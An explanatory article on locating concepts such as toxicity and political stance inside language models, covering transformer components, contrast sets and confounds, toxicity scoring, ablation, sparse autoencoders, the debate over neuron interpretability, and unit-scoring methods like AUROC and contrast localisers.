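# Locating concepts such as toxic or political content inside language models, and what a location does not guarantee

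## What it means to locate a concept in a language model

Concept localization is the search for the parts of a language model that carry a particular concept, such as toxic language or political leaning. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. A language model is a network of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network predicts the next piece of text well. Nobody assigns a part of the network to insults or politics, so researchers have to look for such a part after training, usually so that they can change the model, for example to make it less abusive without retraining all of it.

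Suppose an engineer runs several thousand insulting comments and several thousand polite ones through a model, picks the hundred neurons whose activity differs most between the two groups, and sets them to zero. An automatic classifier then rates the model's writing a third less toxic than before, and the engineer reports having found the toxicity neurons and switched them off. That conclusion can be wrong even if all the results are accurate. The hundred neurons may respond to swear words in the input and have little to do with what the model writes. Or the model may now write worse English in general.

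### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are almost all transformers, a design that processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads followed by a feed-forward block. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and altering parts of models, write the passage of a token's vector $x$ through layer $l$ as two additions:

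$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{Attention}^{l}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{FF}^{l}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

The attention term also depends on the vectors of other tokens, and the equations omit some steps that rescale the vector.

The running vector $x$ is the residual stream. Layers only add to it, so at any depth it equals the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all earlier attention heads and feed-forward blocks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, gives the full equation. This additive structure is a large part of why localization looks feasible, because the final prediction breaks down into contributions from separate components, and a researcher can remove one contribution and run the rest.

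Attention heads carry information between tokens. For every token, a head computes how much weight to give to the tokens before it, and adds a mixture of information from them, in those proportions, to the residual stream. A feed-forward block handles each token by itself, and its elements are the neurons of the engineer's report. In the notation of Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, the block computes

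$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\, v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(x \cdot k_i)$$

Each term of the sum is one neuron. It has two vectors that stay fixed after training, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. For each token, the model takes the dot product of the residual stream and the key vector, then applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ to get the neuron's activation $m_i$, a single number. The neuron then adds its value vector, multiplied by $m_i$, to the residual stream. Lee and colleagues studied GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019 with 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each, or 98,304 neurons in total. Many newer models have a gated version of the block, in which a second set of weights helps to determine the activation. According to *Weight Patching* (2026), each neuron in the gated version still contributes its activation times a fixed vector.

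Because the value vector does not depend on the input, a researcher can inspect it without running the model. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, found that value vectors often encode concepts that people can recognise, and that these vectors promote the matching words in the output. If $e_w$ is the model's vector for a word $w$, and we ignore the effect of later layers, neuron $i$ multiplies the word's probability by $\exp(m_i\, e_w \cdot v_i)$ before the model rescales all probabilities to sum to one. In GPT-2 medium, neuron 771 of layer 12 most strongly promotes words such as "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", while neuron 770 of layer 19 promotes profanities along with "garbage" and "trash". Such word lists are one reason why people speak of toxicity neurons. The lists show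 which words a neuron would promote if it became active, but not how often it becomes active.

A unit is any part of a model that a researcher can score and alter separately. It can be a neuron, an attention head, or a single weight, such as one of the 1,024 numbers in a GPT-2 medium key vector.

### What "where" can mean inside a network

The order of a model's layers matters. Layer 12 writes to the residual stream before layer 13 reads from it, and swapping the two would generally change the computation. It is therefore meaningful to say that a concept appears in the late layers.

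The neurons within a layer have no such order. The feed-forward block is a sum, and a sum comes out the same whatever the order of its terms. If someone exchanges neurons 770 and 3,000 of a layer, moving each key vector together with its value vector, every prediction of the model stays as it was, though the profanity neuron now has the number 3,000. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) contains the general rule. In the notation above, with $b_j$ for a constant offset that Lee and colleagues omit, any reordering $\pi$ of the neurons satisfies

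$$\sum_{j} v_{\pi(j)}\,\sigma(k_{\pi(j)}\cdot x + b_{\pi(j)}) = \sum_{j} v_{j}\,\sigma(k_{j}\cdot x + b_{j})$$

*Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) proves that this also holds for gated blocks, provided that both sets of input weights move together with the output weights. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes how attention heads within a layer can also swap places.

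Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, extended the argument to individual coordinates of the residual stream. Sweeney relabelled them at random in seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and adjusted the weights to match. The models' raw output scores changed by at most about 0.0001, which is rounding error. In a related test, none of the ten highest-ranking coordinates matched the original ten, although the model behaved as before. In many recent models the signs can also flip, so coordinate 17 in one copy can correspond to minus coordinate 203 in another. Sweeney concludes that the question "which neuron is this?" has no definite answer until someone fixes a coordinate system.

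In practice, coordinates mostly keep their places when developers train an existing model further. Sweeney measured retention between 96.2 and 100 percent in two families of models. Across models from separate training runs, only 0.5 to 3.1 percent of coordinates had a stable counterpart. These figures are for the residual stream, and neurons may differ somewhat, but a finding about neuron 770 of layer 19 is best read as applying to one trained model and perhaps to models trained further from it.

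Neurons are still not arbitrary units. Reordering them leaves the output unchanged, but replacing two neurons with two mixtures of them generally changes it, because the function $\sigma$ acts on each activation separately. For this reason, *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) treats the neurons of a feed-forward block as privileged axes by construction, and notes that the residual stream has no comparable nonlinearity. It also cautions that a privileged axis need not stand for a single concept.

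A region is a set of units that someone has selected because they seem to carry a concept. Unlike a patch of brain tissue, it has no borders or neighbours. Lee and colleagues' toxic region consisted of 128 value vectors, about 0.13 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 medium, and the seven they list individually come from layers 12, 13, 16, 18 and 19. We can ask how many units a region has and how they divide among the layers, but asking whether they lie close together within a layer is meaningful only for models that researchers have deliberately trained to have a spatial layout.

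### Toxicity scores and perplexity

The engineer's "a third less toxic" describes a classifier's output. Researchers have most often used Perspective API as the classifier, a free online service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores text from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion.

Two datasets recur in this work. According to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, the Jigsaw dataset contains 159,571 training comments and 63,978 test comments from English Wikipedia talk pages, each labelled toxic if most of its human annotators marked it so. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) provides about 100,000 half-sentences from web pages for a model to complete, drawn in equal numbers from four bands of Perspective toxicity score. The Jigsaw comments are good for finding units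 that respond to toxic text, and the prompts are good for testing whether a model produces it. A unit that distinguishes toxic comments from others can still have little effect on whether the model's completions are toxic.

Gehman and colleagues had each model write 25 continuations per prompt. They reported the worst score for each prompt, averaged across prompts, and how often at least one continuation reached 0.5, their threshold for toxic text. The small version of GPT-2 reached that threshold for 88 percent of the toxic prompts and 48 percent of the harmless ones. Other studies report averages over single continuations, which are lower and can't be compared with these figures.

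Perspective's toxicity scores matched human judgment less well on machine-written text, the kind that any test of an altered model depends on. Gehman and colleagues rated 100 web documents themselves and agreed with Perspective on 88 percent of comparisons, with a correlation of 0.83. On 100 passages by GPT-2, agreement fell to 80 percent and the correlation to 0.65. Perspective also tends to overrate the toxicity of texts that mention a minority identity and texts in African American English, partly because it relies on swear words and slurs. The dataset card for Hugging Face's *JigsawToxicityPred* includes a similar warning about swearing in the Jigsaw comments. An intervention that removed only profanity could lower the score considerably while the model still expressed contempt in polite language.

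A given score also has no fixed meaning. Gehman and colleagues read it as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) dispute that reading in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, because Jigsaw normalized the scores on data in which half the texts were toxic, far more than in ordinary text. Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without numbering the versions. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, a net drop of 49 percent in the number of toxic prompts. A difference between two papers from different years may therefore come from the classifier alone. Comparisons within one study are much safer if all texts were scored at about the same time. Rescoring old results will be impossible after 31 December 2026, when the service ends according to Jigsaw's *Sunset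 Announcement and Transition Period*.

A model that produces gibberish will also get a low toxicity score, so researchers need a second measure to detect damage. The usual one is perplexity, which expresses how badly a model predicts ordinary text. For a text of $N$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$ it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\Big)$$

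A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. A rise in perplexity after an intervention is a sign of damage. The lack of a rise is weaker evidence that the intervention did no damage, because perplexity is an average over one kind of text, often Wikipedia articles, and can miss a loss confined to other kinds of tasks.

### Reading, use and control

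The engineer's sentence contains three claims: that one can read the concept from the chosen neurons, that the model uses this information, and that changing the neurons controls the model's behaviour. A survey of knowledge localization posted in August 2026 makes much the same division, into representational, causal and editable localization. The editable category covers only changes to a model's weights, but much of the work on toxicity changes activations while the model runs.

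Reading is the easiest to establish. Lee and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as its input, to separate toxic from non-toxic Jigsaw comments. They gave it the residual stream at the last layer, averaged over all the tokens of a comment, and it correctly classified 94 percent of the comments held back from training. (Accuracy can overstate how well a probe works when one label is much more common than the other, since a rule that always gives the common label also scores well.) The result shows that the residual stream contains information about toxicity. This is expected, because an insulting comment often contains insulting words, and their vectors enter the stream at the very start. The probe cannot show whether anything later in the computation depends on that information. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe probing as a way to rank candidates,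 which researchers typically then test causally. The engineer's choice of a hundred neurons by their difference in activity is also evidence about reading.

To show that a model uses certain units, someone has to change them and observe the output. The common method is ablation, which removes a unit's contribution, as the engineer did by setting neurons to zero. Lee and colleagues instead increased the activation of units in GPT-2 medium. They first trained the model to avoid toxic text with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that takes pairs of continuations and makes the preferred one more probable. On 1,199 prompts known to provoke toxic output, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic value vectors were almost unchanged, but their activation had dropped because small changes across all the layers had shifted the residual stream away from the key vectors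 that trigger these neurons. When Lee and colleagues reactivated the neurons, the toxic output returned, so the neurons can evidently drive toxic text in this model. The experiment doesn't show whether the model could produce such text without them, which an ablation would test.

Control asks for more. Zhang and colleagues observe that the same operations, such as zeroing a unit or replacing its activation, serve both to diagnose a cause and to steer a model, and that only the purpose differs. For a diagnosis, any clear change in the output will do. Someone who wants control needs a change of the right kind and size that leaves the rest of the model's behaviour alone. Lee and colleagues tried several ways of lowering toxicity in GPT-2 medium, and chose the strength of each subtraction so that perplexity would end up close to that of the DPO model:

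| Change to the model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Subtract the value vector of neuron 770, layer 19 | 0.305 | 23.30 |
| Subtract the main direction shared by the 128 toxic value vectors | 0.268 | 23.48 |
| Subtract the probe's direction | 0.245 | 23.56 |
| DPO training | 0.208 | 23.34 |

Subtracting a single value vector lowered toxicity by a third, as in the engineer's report, and raised perplexity modestly. This shows some control over toxicity but is poor evidence about its location. The subtraction took place at the last layer regardless of neuron 770's activation, so it pushed the residual stream in a certain direction rather than switching the neuron off. The probe's direction worked better, but it is not a component of the model, because Lee and colleagues obtained it by training a separate classifier. DPO worked best, although its training did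 not specify which part of the model to change.

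## Choosing the examples and the kind of unit to search

A search for a concept starts with a contrast set: two groups of texts, one with the concept and one without. Researchers run both groups through the model and look for units that respond differently to them. The two groups are the search's only definition of "toxic" or "left-wing", so it will find whatever distinguishes them, including differences nobody intended.

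### Confounds and matched pairs

Toxic comments contain more swear words than clean ones, and the two groups often differ in topic and length as well. A simple case shows how much this can matter. Suppose a unit's average activation rises by $t$ when a comment is toxic and by $s$ when it contains swearing, and that the two effects add up. If a share $p_1$ of the toxic comments and a share $p_0$ of the clean ones contain swearing, and the groups are otherwise alike, the unit's average activation differs between them by

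$$t + (p_1 - p_0)\,s$$

Suppose 60 percent of the toxic comments and 5 percent of the non-toxic ones contain swearing. A unit that responds only to swearing, with $t=0$ and $s=2$, shows a difference of 1.1. A unit that responds only to toxicity, with $t=1$ and $s=0$, shows a difference of 1 and ranks below it. Collecting more comments of the same kind makes both figures more precise but doesn't change the ranking. The swearing term disappears only if swearing is equally common in both groups.

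A comment's length can affect the result, depending on how researchers combine its token activations into one score. If they take the highest activation, longer comments have more chances of a high score because they contain more tokens. Averaging over tokens avoids this, but a single slur in a long comment then has little effect on the score.

The usual remedy is to write or select matched pairs, which differ in the concept and share as much as possible of everything else. The pairs below are invented examples:

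| Concept | Held constant | Text with the concept | Text without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Swearing | You did a damn stupid job on this page. | You did a damn good job on this page. |
| Toxicity | Topic | Only an idiot would write this paragraph about vaccines. | Only a specialist could write this paragraph about vaccines. |
| Toxicity | Group mentioned | Immigrants are too lazy to learn the language. | Immigrants are often quick to learn the language. |
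| Toxicity | Length | Get lost, nobody wants you on this page. | Come back, everyone wants you on this page. |
| Political topic | Neutral tone | Ministers will vote on the minimum wage on Tuesday. | Musicians will play in the town hall on Tuesday. |
| Left-leaning stance | Subject matter | The government should raise the minimum wage this year. | The government should abolish the minimum wage this year. |

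In every toxicity pair, the clean text is also friendlier, so a unit that responds to blame in general would be mistaken for a toxicity unit. Adding civil criticism to the clean texts, such as "This paragraph is wrong and I have removed it", would reveal the mistake, because the unit would respond to those texts too.

Political topic and political stance need different examples. To find units for topic, researchers compare political with non-political texts and balance the views expressed in the political ones. For stance, both texts in a pair must be political and address the same question. Pairs about a single question are not enough. If one text calls for raising the minimum wage and the other for abolishing it, the search could find units for the verbs "raise" and "abolish". Adding a pair about tuition fees helps, because the left-leaning text may be the one that calls for abolishing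 them.

Sometimes no wording can separate two concepts. In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a small model on 37 novels from the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries and tested it with 665 short prompts. They labelled each prompt with whichever of 11 concepts it contained. "His wife", for example, counts as marriage, female and male, so a unit that responds to "wife" will seem to detect at least two concepts. In the layer with the most selective units, a unit's score for its second-best concept was on average only 22 percent below its score for the best. Some of this overlap probably comes from the prompts rather than the model.

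Strict matching can also narrow the concept. If all the toxic examples are insults to a person's intelligence, the resulting region may have little to do with threats or contempt for a group.

### Recognising toxic text and producing it

The units that respond when a model reads toxic text may differ from those that lead it to write such text. The key vector that triggers a neuron and the value vector the neuron adds may also relate to different concepts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, gives the example of neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. This neuron promotes the word "John" when a prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate it did not mention John.

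Searching the residual stream for groups of similar activations seems to return mostly what the model has just read. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) sorted the activations of individual tokens from Wikipedia text into clusters, and used a language model to judge whether the current token or the next one best explained each cluster. The current token alone explained 93.4 percent of clusters in Llama 3.1 8B and 96.3 percent in Qwen3 8B. All the remaining clusters involved both tokens. These figures depend on the language model's judgments.

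The Jigsaw comments are enough for a study of recognition, but a study of production needs text that the model itself writes. Gehman and colleagues collected 25 continuations per prompt, which suggests comparing toxic and harmless continuations of the same prompt. The activations at the end of the prompt are identical for all 25, because the continuations differ only through random sampling. Once a toxic word has appeared, the model is reading toxic text as well as writing it. The informative tokens are therefore those after two continuations have diverged but before either becomes offensive. Another option is to compare prompts that look equally harmless but lead to toxic continuations at different rates.

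A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), selected neurons both by the inputs that activate them and by what they add to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the model with the neurons' value vectors worked about as well as steering it with trained methods.

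Similarly, a unit that separates left-leaning from right-leaning articles may have no effect on the model's own answers to political questions.

### A failed search for a toxicity direction

Models trained to follow instructions complicate the search further because they may refuse toxic requests. This may explain part of a failure that Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) report in an appendix to *From Directions to Cones*. They were looking for a direction in activation space along which toxicity varies, and used ToxiGen, a dataset of 274,000 toxic and benign phrases about minority groups. Since both kinds of phrase concern these groups, the mention of a minority does not distinguish toxic phrases from benign ones.

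Yu and colleagues obtained one candidate by difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation vector of the benign phrases from that of the toxic ones. For another, they took the difference between the activations of a model that generates toxic text and those of a model that does not. They tested each candidate by ablation. With $\hat r$ for the direction, scaled to length one, this replaces every residual stream vector $x$, at all layers and tokens, by

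$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$$

so that nothing along $\hat r$ remains. Removing the difference between the two models made the output unintelligible. After removal of the difference-in-means direction, the model no longer refused outright with a phrase such as "I cannot respond", but it still would not produce toxic text. Yu and colleagues concluded that they had no valid toxicity direction and went no further.

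The choice of contrast plausibly explains the unintelligible output. Two models can differ in many ways besides toxicity, so the difference between them may include things that ordinary writing depends on. The other result suggests that the difference-in-means direction included part of the refusal mechanism, because toxic phrases are also the ones such a model tends to refuse. Yu and colleagues give no figures for either test, so both explanations are guesses.

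Their method did work for the truth of simple statements. In Qwen2.5 7B, removing a single direction changed the answer from "yes" to "no" for every true statement in the test. Truth was an easier target because the model only had to answer yes or no. Lee and colleagues lowered toxicity in GPT-2 medium by subtracting their probe's direction, so the failure does not show that every model lacks a direction for toxicity. But GPT-2 medium only continues text and has no training in refusal.

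### The candidate units

Researchers also have to decide what kind of unit to score. Each kind makes some findings possible and others unlikely:

| Unit | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Which inputs activate it and which words it promotes | Concepts that exist only in combinations of neurons; information that attention heads carry |
| Attention head | How information moves between tokens, for example from the name of a group to a remark about it | What later feed-forward blocks do with the information |
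| Layer | The depth at which a concept becomes readable or an intervention works | Everything finer; altering a whole layer also disturbs its other functions |
| Weight | The smallest possible change to the stored model | The meaning of the change, since a single number is hard to interpret |
| Direction | A concept spread over many neurons | Concepts that need several directions or a curved shape; the components that write and read the concept |
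| Sparse-autoencoder feature | Concepts that nobody listed in advance | Whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct |

Searches over different kinds of unit can complement each other. Yu and colleagues searched one layer at a time before looking for several directions, and found that interventions on truth worked best at 60 to 75 percent of the model's depth.

They also found that more than one direction can represent the concept. In Qwen2.5 7B they identified five mutually perpendicular directions, and ablating random mixtures of the five changed the answer every time. In the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the success rate fell from 100 percent with one or two directions to 27.1 percent with five. Removing a single direction may therefore leave others through which the concept still affects the output. The clusters of Specht and colleagues allow for curved shapes as well as straight lines, but the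 median share of tokens that belonged to any cluster was only about 45 percent.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Anthropic (2023) judged the neuron a poor unit for human understanding because many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. Its best-known example is a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

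The leading explanation has been superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines it as the representation of more features than there are neurons, in directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. It depends on the features being sparse, so that few of them are active at the same time. Two neurons, for instance, can represent three concepts by means of the directions

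$$(1,\,0), \qquad \left(-\tfrac12,\, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad \left(-\tfrac12,\, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The dot product of any two of these directions is $-\tfrac12$. When one concept is active with strength 1, the measured value is 1 along its direction and $-\tfrac12$ along the others, and a function that sets negative numbers to zero removes the error. If two concepts are active together, the measured value for each is only $\tfrac12$, so the arrangement works well as long as this rarely happens. The first neuron has a non-zero value for all three concepts, so anyone who studied it alone would find it polysemantic.

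Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a toy experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a network with 30 neurons to represent 400 features. When many features were active at once, the network assigned one neuron to each of 30 features and did not represent the rest. As features became rarer, it used arrangements such as four features on three neurons and three features on two. The experiment shows that superposition can arise in training, but it does not measure how much superposition a full-size language model contains.

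Polysemantic neurons can have other causes. Suppose two concepts lie at right angles to each other but diagonally to the axes of two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both concepts, even though each concept could have its own neuron. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this case and two others: non-linear representations, and compositional representations that do not consist of separate features.

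A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that researchers train to separate the overlapping directions. It turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list $h$, in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs $x$ from that list:

$$h = \text{TopK}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d h + b_d$$

TopK, one of several ways to enforce sparsity, keeps the largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Each entry of $h$ is a feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is its direction. The method assumes that networks store at least some features as directions that may overlap, as the essay *Methodological disaster zone* explains. Training requires no labels, so researchers use a contrast set only afterwards, to look for the features that respond to toxicity or politics.

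Mahran and Simbeck's autoencoders turned vectors of 896 numbers into between 2,688 and 4,480 features and kept 50 of them active. The cosine similarity between an original vector and its reconstruction (1 means the same direction) was 0.71 in the first layer and 0.83 to 0.90 in the others. A concept that lies in the part the reconstruction misses will not show up as a feature.

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared autoencoder features with the model's own units in Gemma 2 2B and a DeepSeek-R1 model. For each of four parts of speech, they listed the 80 most active units of each kind. In Gemma, about 38 percent of the model's own units on these lists appeared on all four, compared with about 18 percent of the features from an autoencoder with 16,000 features. They then tried to remove single concepts without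 harming the others. A method that dampens activations in proportion to how typical they are of the concept gave better results with autoencoder features in 38 of 40 comparisons. Setting units to zero gave better results with features in only 19 of 40, so the benefit depended on the kind of intervention. The units that the paper calls neurons are coordinates of a layer's hidden state, so the comparison does not show whether features are better than feed-forward neurons.

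### The dispute over neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the older view, including the evidence from Inception v1. The essay attributes the confusing neurons in that model's late layers to architectural faults and weak tools. When Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements, but the same size and data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

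The main figure for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. The essay attributes much of the apparent disorder to neurons' responses expanding during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain the original letters, so the responses look unrelated to someone who doesn't know this history.

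Cammarata calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis, and warns that the 90 percent depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be before researchers ignore it. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump, and whether that is one job or several is partly a matter of definition. More importantly, a search for political stance could rank such a neuron highly because of its topic, whatever opinion the text expresses.

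Cammarata and four Goodfire colleagues followed with more systematic evidence in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many small feed-forward blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations to zero increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is fairly easy for the present purpose, because a description such as "rude language" would separate toxic comments from random text even if the neuron responded only to swearing. Matched pairs would be a harder test. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

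Shone and Dunlap approached the question from the output side, using the J-lens to read what a neuron adds to the residual stream. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe this lens as an average of Jacobians, matrices that capture how small changes at one point affect later results. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Neurons can still respond to more than one kind of input, as the John neuron does. The result also depends on the lens, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that noisy positions can corrupt its average.

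Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features. If this holds generally, it weakens one of the main reasons for training an autoencoder first.

According to the news site Newsroom America (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Another objection came from Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's, because someone can know what most neurons do individually without knowing how they work together.

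*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a direct reply, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. For each token, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the number grew from about 14,000 to about 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. Even if each neuron is easy to describe, nobody can follow 286,000 by hand. The study did not test the claim that 90 percent of poles have one main job.

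Some evidence for the older view concerns other units or other kinds of model. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that combinations of neurons explained the image model AlexNet better than single neurons did. In the self-published experiment *I ran an fMRI on LLMs*, jskim removed the 20 units most selective for a category of words and found almost no effect, whereas removing one direction greatly reduced how well the category could be read. But Qwen2.5 7B had 3,584 of these units, the width of its residual stream, so they were coordinates of the stream and not feed-forward neurons. Removing 20 of them is also a much smaller change than removing a direction that involves about 2,000.

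The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, because a neuron can have a single function even when a concept depends on many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Toxic language is broader than a single fact, and Lee and colleagues list some toxic neurons that promote insults and others that promote profanity. A search for one toxicity neuron is therefore unlikely to succeed, even if Cammarata is right about neurons in general.

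Groups of neurons are a possible compromise. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) describes a method for building each feature from a few neurons that tend to be active together. In tests on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these features steered the models better than sparse-autoencoder features and difference-in-means directions did. Related concepts often shared some neurons, so switching off a group to suppress one concept could also affect related ones.

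## Scoring units and selecting a region

Once researchers have chosen a contrast set and a kind of unit, they need a rule for scoring each unit and a cut-off for selecting the units that belong to the region. Most scoring rules measure either how well a unit's activity separates the two groups of texts or how much the unit contributes to a prediction. A unit can score very high on one measure and low on the other.

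### Expert scores

The expert score treats each neuron as if it were a toxicity classifier and grades its performance. Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, ran 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic Jigsaw comments through a range of models with between 1.5 and 40 billion parameters. They scored every output of the linear layers outside the attention blocks, which includes the feed-forward neurons. A neuron responds to each token separately, so they kept only its highest response in each comment, measured before the nonlinear function. If $z_{m,t}^{i}$ is the response of neuron $m$ to token $t$ of comment $i$, the neuron's value for the whole comment is

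$$z_m^{i} = \max_t\, z_{m,t}^{i}$$

The expert score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of these values. It equals the fraction of toxic–clean comment pairs in which the toxic comment has the higher value, with ties counting as half.

Suppose a neuron's values are 3.1, 2.4, 1.9 and 0.8 on four toxic sentences and 2.0, 1.1, 0.6 and 0.2 on four clean ones. Pairing each toxic sentence with each clean one gives 16 pairs. The toxic values 3.1 and 2.4 each exceed all four clean values, 1.9 exceeds three and 0.8 exceeds two. The toxic value is therefore higher in 4 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 13 pairs, so the neuron's AUROC is 13/16, or 0.8125.

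Earlier work on expert neurons used average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. Suau and colleagues found that average precision and AUROC behave comparably, but preferred AUROC because a random classifier always scores 0.5. Its average precision depends on the share of examples that are toxic, and would be about 0.2 with 500 toxic comments out of 2,500.

The method is cheap. Each comment needs one ordinary run of the model, and the same 2,500 runs provide the scores for all neurons.

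A neuron whose activation becomes strongly negative on toxic text gets an AUROC near 0, although it separates toxic from non-toxic text as well as a neuron with a score near 1. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein language models, deals with this by using one minus the AUROC for neurons whose activations are mostly negative. Using a neuron's maximum activation in each text can also create a considerable bias towards long texts. If a neuron exceeds some level on 1 percent of tokens at random, it will do so at least once in 18 percent of 20-token comments and 63 percent of 100-token comments.

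The more basic limitation is that the score is computed only from text given to the model. Suau and colleagues later damped the expert neurons, which made the text the models generated less toxic, but a high AUROC does not guarantee this effect.

### The contrast localiser

Neuroscientists locate the language areas of a person's brain by comparing brain activity during the reading of sentences with activity during the reading of meaningless strings. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied this procedure to language models. They used 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, recorded each unit's activation at the last token, and compared the two groups with Welch's t-test:

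$$t = \frac{\bar a_1 - \bar a_0}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_0^2/n_0}}$$

Here $\bar a_1$ and $\bar a_0$ are the unit's mean activations in the two groups, $s_1^2$ and $s_0^2$ the variances, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ the numbers of texts. The units with the highest $t$ form the region.

For the neuron in the example above, the means are 2.05 and 0.975, and $t$ is about 1.73. If its highest activation were 31 instead of 3.1, the difference between the means would grow from about 1.1 to about 8, but $t$ would fall to 1.10 because the variance would grow even more. The AUROC would stay at 0.8125 because it depends only on the order of the values. $t$ and the AUROC can therefore rank the same neurons differently, especially when a few texts cause extreme activations.

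AlKhamissi and colleagues recorded the output of each transformer block, so their units are coordinates of the residual stream at different depths, not feed-forward neurons. Llama 3 8B has 32 blocks with 4,096 outputs each, or 131,072 units, so the top 1 percent is about 1,311 units. Layers only add to the residual stream, so a coordinate that differs between the groups after one block is likely to differ after the next. Some of the 1,311 units may therefore be the same coordinate counted at several depths.

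The localiser needed only 480 short runs per model, and it worked well for language as a whole. Removing the top 1 percent of units left models unable to complete "The quick brown fox", while removing equally many random units did not. But sentences and non-words are about as different as two groups of texts can be. AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units for demanding reasoning, by contrasting hard with easy arithmetic, and for theory of mind, the ability to reason about other people's beliefs, by contrasting ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs or maps. They found specialised units for reasoning in three of ten models and for theory of mind in four.

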